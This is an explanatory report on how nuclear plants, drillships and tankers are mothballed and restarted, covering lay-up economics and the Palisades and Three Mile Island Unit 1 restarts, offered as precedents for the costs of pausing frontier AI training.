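# Mothballing and restarting nuclear plants, chip factories and particle accelerators as precedents for an AI pause

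## How large facilities are stopped, kept ready and restarted

Some nuclear reactors, chip factories and particle accelerators have restarted after standing idle for months or even decades, while others never ran again. Ships and offshore drilling rigs go through this cycle more often because their owners idle them when the rates they earn fall far enough. Economists have studied those decisions since the 1960s.

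A pause in training frontier AI models, the most capable of the day, would raise a question that the owners of all these facilities have had to answer: how much does it cost to stop and keep the option to resume? Developers train these models on training clusters, large sets of connected AI chips that work together on one model. A pause would leave the clusters, their staff and their electricity contracts in place, at least at first. Somebody would then have to decide what to keep and who would pay for it.

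### From full operation to demolition

A facility in warm standby has stopped producing but keeps its staff, utilities and permits, so it can restart in days or weeks. In cold standby, most systems are off and few people remain, but the owner preserves the plant so that it can restart in months or years. Decommissioning retires a facility permanently and ends with its dismantling.

| State | What the owner still has | What has gone | Time to restart |
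|---|---|---|---|
| Full operation | Everything | Nothing | None |
| Warm standby | Staff, utilities, permits, working equipment | Output and income | Days or weeks |
| Cold standby | Preserved equipment, a small crew, usually the permits | Most trained staff, running systems, regular orders to suppliers | Months or years |
| Decommissioning | Buildings and whatever equipment is still in place | The permission to operate, nearly all staff, then the equipment piece by piece | Years, if at all |
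| Demolition | The land, perhaps a grid connection | The facility | As long as building a new one |

Mothballing a facility means stopping it and actively preserving it for possible later use. Lay-up is the treatment that protects the idle equipment, for example by filling pipes with treated water (wet lay-up) or keeping them dry (dry lay-up). Shipowners use "lay-up" more loosely to mean mothballing a whole ship.

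Owners facing the same market do not all keep their idle equipment equally ready. *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, by Martin and Brandão, describes how owners idled drillships, the floating rigs that drill in deep water, after the oil price crash of 2014. Some "warm-stacked" their ships, laying off part of the crew but keeping the vessel running and ready. Others "cold-stacked" them, removing the whole crew and storing the ship at the lowest possible expense. In December 2018, 52 of the world's 109 drillships were idle, 34 of them warm-stacked and 18 cold-stacked. Martin and Brandão interpret the choice as a sign of how soon each owner expected the market to recover.

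Idle equipment decays in ways its designers did not plan for. In a guide to the ageing of idle reactors, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warns that the unusual conditions of a long shutdown can cause new kinds of ageing that impair components' safety functions. For plants whose construction stopped halfway, the guide lists corrosion, pitting, seized parts, cracked concrete and peeling coatings. To protect their equipment, operators in six countries, including Brazil and Slovakia, reported wrapping stored parts with desiccant, filling vessels with nitrogen, heating motor windings to keep damp out and turning machine shafts from time to time. These measures are simple, but they take trained people and many hours of work for as long as the halt lasts.

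*Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), in the US Electric Power Research Institute's *EPRI Journal*, reports that wet lay-up, or storing equipment full of water, has kept reactors' steam supply systems sound for more than a decade when the water's chemistry was carefully controlled. Where preservation is poor, the damage tends to be found late in the restart, when it costs the most. The standard American example is the Palisades reactor in Michigan, whose owner skipped lay-up because it intended to close the plant permanently.

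Some deterioration begins before a facility shuts down. Operators probably defer necessary maintenance on units heading for retirement, according to Kathryn Huff, a nuclear engineer and former US Department of Energy official, and Nathan Ryan, whose article is summarised in the American Nuclear Society's *Huff shares insight into restarting decommissioned reactors*. Planning for decommissioning also begins before a plant fully ceases operation, according to PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory. A facility that closes unexpectedly may therefore be in better condition than one whose owner expected the closure.

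A facility's staff can't be preserved the way its equipment can. At nuclear plants, licensing and training operators often determines how long a restart takes. Informal expertise and safety culture are also hard to rebuild once the people who had them have left, according to the EPRI Journal article. Paper records can replace some of that knowledge, and good ones give evidence of a component's condition, which spares the owner some inspections.

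Permits also become harder to use over time, even if nobody revokes them. US law does not forbid restarting a permanently closed reactor, but the process becomes much more complex once dismantling has gone ahead without planning for a restart. Rules also change during a halt, and the IAEA's *Management of Delayed Nuclear Power Plant Projects* lists updating a stalled project to meet current licensing requirements among the project managers' main tasks, along with retaining staff and preserving equipment.

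Idle facilities also lose suppliers. A manufacturer with no orders stops making a part, and the owner finds out only when trying to buy one. Meanwhile, the owner still has to pay for utilities, because an idle plant needs power for heating, ventilation and pumps. Some facilities cannot cut these costs below a certain level. According to EPRI Journal's *The Long Wait*, during Japan's long reactor shutdown the spent fuel needed continuous cooling and the control rooms stayed staffed, even though the reactors produced no power.

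A reactor cannot be restarted once it has been demolished. About 200 power reactors worldwide have shut permanently, and EPRI's *Recommissioning Nuclear* counts only a small fraction of them as candidates for restart. Many reached the end of their working lives under rules that require a "greenfield", which means removing the equipment, demolishing the buildings and covering the site with grass. Decommissioning a reactor usually takes 15 to 20 years, so the option to restart is lost gradually after the official closure. An owner who changes course early may still have most of the plant.

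### Carrying cost, restart cost and the break-even rule

Moving a facility into a deeper state of shutdown costs much less than bringing it back. The carrying cost is the yearly cost of keeping a stopped facility in a given state. The restart cost is the one-time cost of returning it to normal operation, and the restart time is how long that takes from the decision to restart.

Take an invented plant with invented figures. Warm standby costs $120m a year, and a restart from it costs $50m. Cold standby costs only $20m a year, but the restart then costs $600m. A halt of two years comes to $290m in warm standby and $640m in cold. A halt of ten years comes to $1,250m and $800m. The two totals meet where the yearly savings of cold standby have paid for its dearer restart:

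break-even length = (600 − 50) / (120 − 20) = 550 / 100 = 5.5 years

Without discounting, warm standby is cheaper than cold standby for any halt shorter than five and a half years. Discounting at 5 per cent a year lowers this threshold to about 4.9 years, because the large cost of cold standby comes at the end.

This calculation leaves out the restart time. Suppose that a restart from cold takes eighteen months longer than one from warm, and that the working plant earns $200m a year above its running costs. The delay costs the owner $300m of income, and the break-even length rises to (550 + 300) / 100 = 8.5 years. An owner who knows in advance when the halt will end can avoid this loss by beginning the restart work eighteen months early, so cold standby is more attractive when the halt has a fixed end than when a halt of the same length is open-ended.

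Doubt about whether the plant will restart shortens the break-even length. If the chance of a restart is only 50 per cent, and the owner learns the outcome at the end of the halt, the expected restart costs halve to $25m for warm standby and $300m for cold. The break-even length falls to 275 / 100 = 2.75 years, or (275 + 150) / 100 = 4.25 years with the slow restart included.

At some point even cold standby is no longer worth the cost. Over ten years it costs this owner $200m in upkeep plus an expected $300m for the restart. If the odds of a restart are even, the running plant would have to be worth more than $1,000m for standby to be better than walking away at no cost. Owners who doubt that a restart will be permitted are therefore more likely to choose the colder states, or demolition, even if every party to the halt would like to keep the option of restarting.

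### The lay-up model of Dixit and Pindyck

The break-even rule requires knowing how long the halt will last, which owners rarely do. They must decide repeatedly whether to act or wait as the market rises and falls. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994), the standard work on this problem, treats a real investment like a financial option, a right to act later that has value as long as its holder has not used it.

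Their lay-up model follows a shipowner whose revenue moves at random. Every switch from one state to another costs money that the owner cannot get back. The best policy consists of four price thresholds:

- The highest is for building. An owner orders a ship only when rates are well above the level that would cover its full cost, because a slump might follow and the purchase is hard to undo.
- The threshold for reactivating a mothballed ship lies lower. The owner still waits until revenue more than covers the running cost, since rates may drop again and waste the money spent on the restart.
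- Lower still is the threshold for mothballing. A working ship keeps sailing at a loss for a while, because stopping costs money, restarting costs more, and the market may recover first.
- Scrapping comes last. An idle ship costs something every year, but scrapping it destroys the chance to profit from a recovery, so the owner pays the upkeep until that chance looks very poor.

Dixit and Pindyck applied the model to a medium-sized oil tanker of 85,000 deadweight tons, using industry figures from 1992. The ship cost $40m to build and $4.4m a year to run. Mothballing it cost $200,000 up front and then $515,000 a year, reactivating it cost $790,000, and its scrap value was $3.4m. Revenue volatility was 15 per cent a year and the discount rate was 5 per cent. Sødal (2003), in *Fuel Cells in Shipping*, used these data to compute the yearly revenue that would trigger each decision. The owner would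 build a ship if revenue rose to $9.59m and reactivate a mothballed one at $4.62m, but would mothball a working ship if revenue fell to $3.32m and scrap it at $2.99m.

Under ordinary accounting, an owner would order a ship once yearly revenue exceeded $6.4m, enough to cover running costs and interest on the purchase price. An owner who follows the model waits until revenue is about 50 per cent higher. Idling an existing ship saves the running cost but adds upkeep, so under ordinary accounting the owner would sail it whenever revenue exceeded about $3.9m and idle it otherwise. One-time costs totalling less than $1m are enough to widen that threshold into a band from $3.32m to $4.62m. Within that band, the ship stays as it is, whether working or idle. Economists call this dependence on past states hysteresis.

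Real firms behave much like this. Dixit (1992) observed in *Investment and Hysteresis* that firms do not invest as soon as the price exceeds their long-run average cost, and that they stay in business for long periods at an operating loss. Greater uncertainty makes them wait even longer before investing or closing. When Sødal raised the volatility to 25 per cent, the building threshold rose to $11.81m and the scrapping threshold fell to $2.24m. The two thresholds in between also moved further apart.

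How wide the band gets depends on the cost of switching, and an older model makes the relation easy to see. Paxson (2016), in *Nordic Nugget*, traces the theory to a 1968 article by the Norwegian economist Jan Mossin, whose model ignores interest and has a short solution:

threshold = (running cost − idle upkeep) ± cube root of (¾ × total switching cost)

In Mossin's example, the running cost is 25, the upkeep is 5 and mothballing and reactivating the ship costs 288 in total. The owner stops the ship when revenue falls to 14 and restarts it when revenue reaches 26. These thresholds are each 6 away from 20, the running cost minus the upkeep. The gap between them grows with the cube root of the switching cost, so cutting that cost to an eighth only halves the gap. Even a fairly cheap restart therefore leaves a wide range of revenue in which the owner keeps the ship as it is, whether running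 or laid up.

When the model includes interest, the timing of the cost also matters. Paxson reran Dixit's version of the example with a 5 per cent interest rate. If the whole cost of 288 falls on stopping, the owner holds out until revenue drops to 4.8 and restarts readily at 23.4. If it all falls on restarting, the owner stops at 17.1 but does not restart until revenue reaches 40.2. Cold standby is like the second case, cheap to enter and expensive to leave, so owners should be fairly willing to go into it and very slow to come out.

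Drillships show the effect at full scale. Martin and Brandão put the cost of reactivating a cold-stacked drillship at $60m, which is more than a year's running costs. They also found that drillship day rates were far more volatile than the tanker's freight rates.

| | Tanker, 1992 ($m a year) | Drillship, 2018 ($ a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Build above | 9.59 | 384,065 |
| Reactivate above | 4.62 | 202,802 |
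| Running cost | 4.40 | 125,000 |
| Mothball below | 3.32 | 69,025 |
| Scrap below | 2.99 | 61,233 |

The tanker's owner restarts the ship when the rate reaches about 1.4 times the rate at which it stopped. For the drillship, the restart rate is almost three times the stopping rate. In late 2018 the average day rate, adjusted for days without work, was $113,750. Martin and Brandão concluded that an idle drillship should stay idle at that rate. By the same thresholds, a working drillship should have kept working, even though it would have lost about $11,000 a day.

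Whether mothballing makes sense depends heavily on its costs. The drillship's owner does better to scrap it directly than to mothball it first if upkeep exceeds roughly $7m a year, against an estimated $5.5m, or if reactivation costs more than about $85m. Sødal found a similar limit for the tanker when he assumed a higher purchase price and lower running costs. With a ship price of $72m and running costs of $2.8m a year, the two middle thresholds disappeared because idling no longer saved enough to cover its own cost. Standby may therefore be hard to justify for a facility whose main cost is its purchase.

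Decay during mothballing also affects when an owner mothballs or scraps a ship. In a variant that allows only one period of mothballing, Sødal let the running cost rise by 3 per cent after the ship had lain idle. The owner then mothballs later, at $3.18m instead of $3.32m, and scraps sooner, at $3.08m instead of $2.98m. These shifts are small, but Sødal notes that a larger rise in the running cost easily makes mothballing pointless.

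Guerra, Kort, Nunes and colleagues (2018) found in *Hysteresis due to Irreversible Exit* that a firm operating at a loss may close for good if the price falls further, but mothball if the price rises enough. This makes sense because the firm has to pay for preservation, and does so only when recovery has become likely enough.

The model describes shipping imperfectly. Its ships never wear out, and its freight rates could grow without limit, whereas in practice building ships pushes high rates down and scrapping them pushes low rates up. Sødal accepts this criticism but argues that the thresholds need not change much. The model also has only one idle state. Martin and Brandão suggest adding a warm one, which would bring the model closer to the choice in the break-even rule.

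### Prices and danger

The main difficulty in applying the model to an AI pause is that it treats a halt as a response to prices, while a pause is a response to danger. A shipowner who waits too long to stop loses their own money, but if the danger is real, an AI developer that waits too long exposes other people to harm that may be irreversible. In the model, uncertainty strengthens the case for operating through bad news. When waiting risks this kind of harm, the same reasoning can favour stopping early.

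The decision to restart also differs, because a shipowner can look up the freight rate and decide alone what to do. No comparable number shows that training has become safe to resume, and the decision might belong to a regulator or to several governments at once. The costs described in the earlier sections would still apply, since pipes corrode and engineers leave for other jobs whatever the reason for the halt. But while a quick, cheap restart has no downside for a shipowner, in an AI pause it would also shorten the breakout time, which is the time a party that breaks the halt needs to reach the outcome the halt is meant to prevent. The other parties would then have less reason to believe in the halt.

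## Restarting the Palisades reactor after a closure meant to be final

Palisades is a single reactor of about 800 megawatts on the Michigan shore of Lake Michigan. Its owner, the power company Entergy, closed it on 20 May 2022 after half a century of operation, although its licence had almost nine years left. Entergy meant the closure to be final and passed the plant to a company that would dismantle it. Four and a half years later, the reactor has fuel in its core again, and its new owner is preparing to start it. Palisades is set to be the first American reactor to return from decommissioning, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

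### The change of plan

Entergy announced in 2016 that it would close Palisades, and in 2017 it set a deadline of May 2022. Workers had removed the fuel from the reactor by 10 June 2022, three weeks after the shutdown. On 28 June the licence passed to Holtec International, a nuclear company that had agreed to decommission the site. Holtec began limited decommissioning work.

In the same year, Holtec asked the US Department of Energy for roughly $2bn to reopen the plant, as ExchangeMonitor's *Expenses of Palisades restart detailed in FOIA trove shared by antinukers* (2023) reported. Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, later obtained the application through a freedom of information request. The department rejected Holtec's application, and the company turned to the department's loan office instead. In September 2023, Holtec announced that a rural electricity cooperative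 would buy the power if the plant reopened.

The restart won public funding in 2024. The Department of Energy approved a loan guarantee of up to $1.52bn, and Michigan's legislature authorised $300m over two budgets. The US Department of Agriculture granted another $1.3bn to cooperatives in Michigan and Indiana to buy the plant's entire output, according to Nuclear News' *Palisades steam generator repairs on NRC docket* (2025). Holtec therefore had a lender and customers before it was allowed to run the reactor.

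### Giving up the authority to operate, and regaining it

To close a reactor permanently, an American owner certifies to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.82, that it has permanently stopped the reactor and permanently removed the fuel. Once the NRC has recorded both certifications, the licence no longer authorises anyone to run the reactor or put fuel back into it. The licence itself remains in force because someone has to stay responsible for the spent fuel and the site.

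The owner can then ask to drop requirements that make sense only for a working reactor. At Palisades the NRC approved a smaller emergency plan, lower insurance cover and a reduced set of technical specifications, the binding limits on how a plant runs. These changes cut the cost of keeping a closed plant, but Holtec had to reverse them to reopen.

Reactors that sit idle with their operating licences intact avoid this step, but Palisades could not. In early 2023 Holtec proposed its own plan for restarting the plant, which combined an exemption from the ban on operating with a series of licence changes to restore the rules in force just before the shutdown. Justin Poole, the NRC's project manager for the plant, describes the plan in *Issuance of Amendment No. 281* (2025). The NRC's web page *Palisades Nuclear Plant* gives the dates of each application and decision. The owner of Three Mile Island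 Unit 1 in Pennsylvania has since set out to restart its closed reactor too.

| What Holtec needed | Applied | NRC decision |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the ban on operating and refuelling | 28 Sept 2023 | 24 July 2025 |
| Transfer of the operating authority to Palisades Energy, a Holtec affiliate, with a quality assurance plan for operation | 6 Dec 2023 | 24 July 2025 |
| Amendment restoring the operating licence and technical specifications | 14 Dec 2023 | 24 July 2025 |
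| Amendment restoring the administrative specifications | 9 Feb 2024 | 24 July 2025 |
| Amendment restoring the full emergency plan | 1 May 2024 | 24 July 2025 |
| Amendment updating the analysis of a broken main steam pipe | 24 May 2024 | 24 July 2025 |
| Amendment on detecting leaks in the main coolant pipes before they break | 5 Feb 2025 | 26 Aug 2025 |
| Amendment allowing repairs to steam generator tubes | 11 Feb 2025 | 30 Oct 2025 |

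The NRC and the Department of Energy also had to assess the environmental effects. They finished in May 2025 and found no significant impact, which spared Holtec a longer environmental impact statement. On 25 August 2025 Palisades Energy withdrew the two certifications, and the operating rules applied again.

Holtec then had to ask the NRC for consent to modify nozzles in the reactor vessel's lid and reinforce welds in the coolant pipes. The NRC was still deciding some of these requests in April 2026. Holtec also asked three times for exemptions from the limits on working hours.

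The NRC wrote new instructions, Inspection Manual Chapter 2562, for light-water reactors that restart after a permanent closure. The chapter covers the move from the inspection regime for a plant in decommissioning to the normal one for a working reactor. Under it, the NRC drew up an inspection plan for Palisades, with a panel to coordinate the inspections and the licensing. By April 2026 the agency had published about twenty inspection reports, covering the repairs, the control room simulator, security, the accounting of nuclear material, an emergency exercise, fire protection and cyber security.

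The owner had certified the closure as permanent, but existing law allowed it to be reversed. That took 22 months from the exemption request to the main approvals. Nearly all of the process was public, so anyone who cared whether Palisades stayed shut had about two years' notice that it might restart.

### How the steam generator tubes cracked

Most of the trouble since then has come from the steam generators. In a reactor of this type, hot radioactive water from the core runs through narrow tubes, and clean water outside the tubes boils into steam for the turbine. Palisades has two steam generators with 8,219 tubes each. The tubes are three quarters of an inch wide, with walls about one millimetre thick. If a tube bursts, radioactive water enters the steam side of the plant, and some radioactivity may reach the open air.

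The tubes can corrode during a halt as well as in operation. Wet lay-up protects them by filling the space around them with very pure, slightly alkaline water from which the operators have removed the oxygen, usually with nitrogen above it to keep air out. If the owner skips it, the damage can develop like this:

1. Years of boiling have left sludge and scale on the tubes, thickest where metal supports hold them. These deposits trap salts and copper.
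2. After the shutdown, air enters. Moisture stays under the deposits and dissolves the trapped salts into a strong, corrosive solution.
3. Oxygen attacks the tube metal and turns copper and iron in the deposits into oxides, which make the surroundings more corrosive still.
4. Pits and tiny cracks form where the metal is under stress, either from manufacture or from the pressure it once held.
5. When the plant heats up again, temperature and pressure drive the cracks deeper into the wall.

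The steam generator tubes at Palisades are made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy prone to stress corrosion cracking. Most plants with newer steam generators use Alloy 690, and by September 2025 nobody had found such a crack in the Alloy 690 tubes of 46 American reactors.

According to *Summary of Conference Call Regarding Steam Generator Tube Inspections* (Poole, 2024), Holtec put the Palisades steam generators into wet lay-up only after it had decided to attempt a restart. It began inspecting the tubes on 24 August 2024. By 3 September its inspectors had recorded 1,417 flaws in 1,032 tubes, the deepest reaching 91 per cent of the way through the tube wall. They counted 1,163 crack indications (signals that look like cracks) at the tube supports, compared with four in the previous inspection, in 2020. Those indications were in about 810 tubes, though several news reports gave 1,163 as the number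 of cracked tubes.

The final count was slightly higher, at 1,466 flaws in 1,039 tubes, according to Poole (2025), *Summary of Second Conference Call Regarding Steam Generator Tube Inspections*. Of these flaws, 1,427 looked like cracks, compared with 56 in 2020. A Holtec spokesman said the first results "were not entirely unpredicted", according to San Onofre Syndrome's *Corrosion exceeds estimates at Michigan nuclear plant US wants to restart*. The Blade's *Holtec knew of problems with Palisades' steam generator tubes* reported that the company knew of the problem before the government finalised its loan.

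The NRC's own engineers doubt that skipped lay-up caused most of the damage to the steam generator tubes at Palisades, although the plant has become the standard American warning about skipping it. In December 2025, Paul Klein, a corrosion specialist on the NRC's staff, gave two main reasons to a panel of independent experts that advises the agency, according to the transcript (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2025). First, when analysts rechecked data from earlier inspections, they found faint signals at many of the places where cracks later appeared, so the cracks were probably growing while the plant still ran. Second, the cracks cluster where the tubes run hottest. About six in ten of the cracks at the tube supports were at the lowest two supports, while the thickest deposits lay higher up. An idle generator is cold throughout, so corrosion during the shutdown should not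 have been concentrated in the parts that run hottest.

Klein said that around 2008 or 2009 the plant received a recommendation to clean the generators chemically, but its owner did not do so. If it had, Klein guessed, "we probably wouldn't be sitting here".

Klein's staff earlier could not rule out some damage during the shutdown, but now think it less likely. Kevin Kamps of Beyond Nuclear disputes this, and said at the same meeting that NRC staff had admitted in January 2025 that Holtec went two years without proper wet lay-up. Both accounts may be partly right. The question is hard to settle because Entergy, which was closing the plant, skipped the tube inspection that normally follows each operating cycle. As a result, nobody knows how many of the cracks formed before the shutdown and how many after.

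### Sleeves instead of new generators

Operators usually plug a cracked tube at both ends. A plugged tube carries no heat, and Palisades may have no more than 15 per cent of the tubes in either generator out of use. Earlier owners had already plugged 666 tubes in generator A, including 308 as a precaution before the generator ran. The inspection added 701 candidates for plugging or repair, and plugging them all would have brought the total to 1,367, or 16.6 per cent. Generator B had only 248 candidates and would have stayed within the limit.

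Holtec's 2022 funding application included about $510m to replace the steam generators, by far its largest item, but the company chose to repair them with sleeves instead. A sleeve is a short, slightly narrower piece of Alloy 690 tube. A remote-controlled tool slides it inside the damaged tube and expands it with water pressure until it grips at both ends. The sleeve then holds the pressure in place of the cracked wall.

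Crews fitted almost 3,000 sleeves in about 730 tubes, but only about 900 of the sleeves cover actual flaws. The tools cannot get past an installed sleeve to fit another one higher up, so the crews also sleeved higher supports where cracks might appear later. Each sleeve narrows the tube a little, and the NRC counts ten to twelve sleeves as one plugged tube. On that basis, the equivalent of 11.1 per cent of the tubes in generator A and 6.4 per cent in generator B are plugged. The crews also plugged 283 tubes and returned 275 previously plugged ones to service.

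Before the repairs, Holtec had tested 23 of the worst flaws under pressure, and none leaked or burst. In October 2025 it finally chemically cleaned the generators, removing thousands of pounds of deposits, including 80 to 90 pounds of copper from each.

Critics want new steam generators. Arnold Gundersen, an engineer with more than fifty years in the nuclear sector, told an NRC advisory subcommittee in August 2025 that "Band-Aids are useless since the steam generators are gangrenous", according to ENR's *Palisades Nuclear Plant Moves Closer to Restart by End of 2025* (2025). He expects the generators to fail before the next refuelling. Kamps notes that Consumers Energy, the plant's first owner, told Michigan's utility regulator in 2006 that the generators needed replacing. Entergy never replaced them, and the NRC did not require it to. Past owners had accepted that the tubes would stay safe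 given good water chemistry and extensive inspections, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Palisades Steam Generator Backgrounder* (2025). The group accuses Holtec of neglecting both.

Kraig Schultz, an opponent from the campaign group Michigan Safe Energy Future, told the advisory committee that the restart should meet a higher standard of proof than usual because, as the first from decommissioning, it would set the precedent for every later one. Alan Blind, another opponent who spoke, asked why the NRC would allow a full 18-month run with so little margin, when a shorter run would bring the next inspection forward.

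Holtec responds that sleeving is an established repair and that its critics misunderstand both the restart and the inspection findings. The NRC staff told the committee that the tubes posed no safety issue for startup. They accepted that Holtec's forecast of tube strength left only a small margin at the supports, but said the forecast rested on pessimistic assumptions. Holtec assumed that every crack found in 2024 had been barely detectable in 2020, which implies that cracks deepen by 9 per cent of the wall thickness per year at full power. The industry average, adjusted for the temperature at Palisades, is 2.15 per cent. Holtec also assumed no benefit from the chemical cleaning. It submitted the final forecast in March 2026 and concluded that the generators should meet the requirements until the next inspection.

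For the first run, the NRC has the better evidence. Holtec tested the worst cracks at the supports at three times the normal pressure difference, and they held. The critics have a stronger case on the longer term. Framatome, the supplier, designed this type of sleeve around 1994, and the sleeve's record comes from other kinds of heat exchanger, where the company knows of no problems. The licence lets a sleeve stay in service for ten years at most, while Holtec expects the plant to run for at least thirty. The forecast was also for about 1,300 more crack indications at the next inspection. Craig Harrington, a member of the advisory committee, said that new cracks pushing the plant towards its plugging limit would be an economic problem, not a safety one. Holtec may therefore have only postponed the $510m bill.

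### From fuel loading to cold shutdown

By July 2026 Holtec had finished the large projects, including new nozzles in the reactor lid and a new fuel-handling machine. More than 5,000 tasks remained, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026). Fuel loading began at the end of August. World Nuclear News' *Fuel loading under way for Palisades restart, Holtec announces* (2026) noted that the core holds 204 fuel assemblies, which are long bundles of fuel rods, and that some had already been used in the reactor before 2022.

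Then one assembly tilted after the handling machine had set it down and let go. Holtec announced on 21 September that loading was on hold. Its engineers had a special retrieval machine designed, built and delivered in two weeks, and used it to recover the assembly. Loading then resumed. By 30 November all the fuel was in place, workers had bolted down the lid of the reactor vessel, and Holtec had declared the plant in "cold shutdown".

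At Palisades, cold shutdown was a step towards startup rather than a mothballed state. The NRC defines a reactor as being in cold shutdown when its cooling water is at atmospheric pressure and below 93 °C. Unlike a plant in cold standby, Palisades had a loaded core and a full workforce. Its staff still had to test the control and safety systems, bring the water up to operating temperature and pressure, start the nuclear chain reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise the power in stages.

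### The promised date and the bill

In 2023 Holtec said Palisades could be running by August 2025. In January 2025 it was aiming for October of that year, and by late summer for the end of the year. After a visit in October 2026, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, hoped for a restart by the end of November and predicted one by the end of the year (Arney 2026, *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*). At the end of November the reactor was still in cold shutdown, 15 months after the first date Holtec gave.

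Licensing explains only part of the delay. The main approvals came in July 2025, a month before the original target. Fuel loading began thirteen months after those approvals because the tubes, the reactor lid and thousands of smaller jobs took longer than Holtec had planned, and some of the repairs needed their own approvals. By the end of November 2026, the restart had been under way for nearly four years, counting from Holtec's first proposal to the NRC in February 2023.

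Holtec does not appear to have published what it has actually spent on the restart. Its 2022 budget of roughly $2bn included the steam generators, about $230m for labour, $45m for complying with NRC rules and $28m for a contract with a partner utility. The loan guarantee and the Michigan money together come to as much as $1.8bn, and the company's own funds would be on top of that. A total near $2bn is therefore plausible, but it is a guess based on the funding, not on accounts. If it is right, Holtec has spent about as much as it originally budgeted without buying the new generators.

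The spending also depends on a licence extension. The present licence expires in March 2031, little more than four years after a restart at the end of 2026. Holtec has told the NRC that it intends to seek an extension to 2051.

Preserving the plant from the first day would have cost much less than the restart, though any figure rests on assumptions. The estimates here assume that each worker costs $200,000 a year, which roughly fits Holtec's own budget, since the 560 people it employed on the restart in January 2025 would cost $224m over two years at that rate. Laying up the steam generators might take fifteen people and another $1m a year for chemicals, nitrogen and power, or $4m a year in all. That comes to $9m for the 27 months between the closure and the 2024 inspection. Keeping the whole plant in cold standby over the same period, with 200 people and $10m a year for materials and services,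 would have cost about $112m.

Lay-up would have cost $9m, against $510m to replace the generators, but in May 2022 the owner expected to demolish the plant. If it had put the chance of a restart at one in ten, lay-up would have been worth the money only if it also had at least about an 18 per cent chance of avoiding the replacement in a restart. If Klein is right that the tubes cracked while the plant was running, lay-up's chance of doing so was probably lower. The tube inspection that Entergy skipped might have been a better use of money, because it would have shown Holtec the state of the generators before Holtec drew up a budget and promised a date.

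## Restarting Three Mile Island Unit 1

Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania's Susquehanna River, has two reactors. Unit 2 partially melted down on 28 March 1979 and never ran again. A subsidiary of EnergySolutions now keeps it in monitored storage, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Site Facts*. The accident did not damage Unit 1, which produced power until 20 September 2019. Its owner, Exelon, closed it because it could not compete with cheap natural gas.

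Exelon spun off its power stations in 2022 as a new company, Constellation. In September 2024, when Unit 1 had been idle for five years, Constellation announced that it would restart the reactor by 2028 and rename it the Crane Clean Energy Center, after a former Exelon chief executive. The steam generators appear to have caused much less trouble than those at Palisades, and the most serious threat to the schedule has come from the power grid.

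### Storage until 2079

Exelon had planned to leave the closed reactor standing for about sixty years. Under this approach, which American regulators call SAFSTOR, the owner maintains and monitors the plant while its radioactivity decays, then dismantles it. Exchange Monitor reported that Unit 1 was to stay in storage until 2079 and that decommissioning it would cost more than $1bn. Managing the spent fuel from 2023 to 2041 would cost about $122m, or nearly $7m a year.

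About 300 employees stayed for the first phase of decommissioning, according to Constellation. World Nuclear News' *SAFSTOR chosen for Three Mile Island decommissioning* reported that Exelon planned to reduce the workforce from 675 in 2017 to 50 in 2022. The spent fuel was to be in dry storage by the end of 2022, which would leave little work for a larger crew.

SAFSTOR is meant to let radioactivity fall, not to keep machinery fit for use, so it isn't mothballing. But it leaves most of the machinery in place, and Patrick White of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, told the trade publication Utility Dive that restarting such a plant may therefore involve less reconstruction. Holtec, the owner of Palisades, has three other closed plants that its spokesman said were too far dismantled to restart "short of putting a new reactor in the reactor vessel".

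### The state of the plant

Constellation inspected the steam generator tubes in spring 2024, for the first time since the shutdown and several months before it announced the restart. According to the NRC's *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center*, the tubes had degraded somewhat but still met the requirements for strength and leak-tightness during the last operating cycle. At Palisades, by contrast, Holtec announced a restart date a year before it found the cracked tubes.

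Constellation does not appear to have published how it preserved the steam generators or the turbine during those five years, so the good result is not evidence for any particular lay-up method.

Other parts of the site had received less care. At the time of a tour in October 2024, grass was growing in the bases of the cooling towers, wild animals were roaming inside them and the guard posts at one entrance were empty (The Japan Times, 2024). One of the towers was partly dismantled, and crews were still repairing it in June 2026. They were also restoring the originally analogue control systems and inspecting the diesel engines.

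The largest known purchase is the main power transformer, which raises the voltage of the plant's electricity for long-distance transmission. Constellation ordered it in 2024 at a reported cost of about $100m, which included strengthening the bridge to the island and taking apart and rebuilding a security checkpoint on the transformer's route. By June 2026 the order consisted of three building-sized units from Hyundai in South Korea, two to install and one to keep as a spare, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TMI owner says Pa. nuclear plant is on track to reopen*. Delivery to the island was under way by mid-August, according to the news list on Constellation's website.

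### A budget of $1.6bn and a buyer for twenty years

Constellation has budgeted about $1.6bn for the restart, including work on the turbine, generator, transformer, and cooling and control systems. In November 2025 the US Department of Energy lent it $1bn. A year earlier the company had said the project could go ahead without a federal loan guarantee. If that was true, the loan made the restart cheaper but was not necessary for it.

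The contract with Microsoft probably mattered more. Constellation announced the contract and the restart on the same day. Microsoft will buy the plant's entire output for 20 years, about 7 million megawatt-hours a year, to match what its data centres use in the region. The electricity will go into the public grid, and Utility Dive reported that nobody plans to build a data centre at the plant. Keith Drudy of the consultancy Studsvik Scandpower thought the price was likely to be at least 10 per cent above the wholesale market price.

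In Dixit and Pindyck's lay-up model, risk makes owners slow to restart. A fixed price for twenty years removes most of that risk, so Constellation could commit $1.6bn to a reactor that had closed only five years earlier because it earned too little.

Keeping the workforce might have been cheaper than closing and restarting the plant. At the $200,000 per worker assumed for Palisades, cutting the staff from 675 to 50 saves $125m a year. If the entire $1.6bn restart budget goes to reversing the effects of the closure, the savings would take 12.8 years to cover it, and the plant will have been shut for only about eight. But if half the budget buys equipment that the plant would have needed anyway, the savings cover the other half in 6.4 years, and closing the plant was the better choice. In 2019, Exelon had no buyer like Microsoft and little reason to spend $125m a year on the chance of finding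 one.

### Operators and other staff

By June 2026 the plant had more than 550 full-time employees, close to the 600 or so that Constellation expects it to need. About 145 of them had worked there before the shutdown. One is Craig Smith, who was at the plant when it closed and now manages its dealings with regulators. Most of the new employees live within 25 miles. Constellation also expects more than 3,000 construction workers to take part in the restart.

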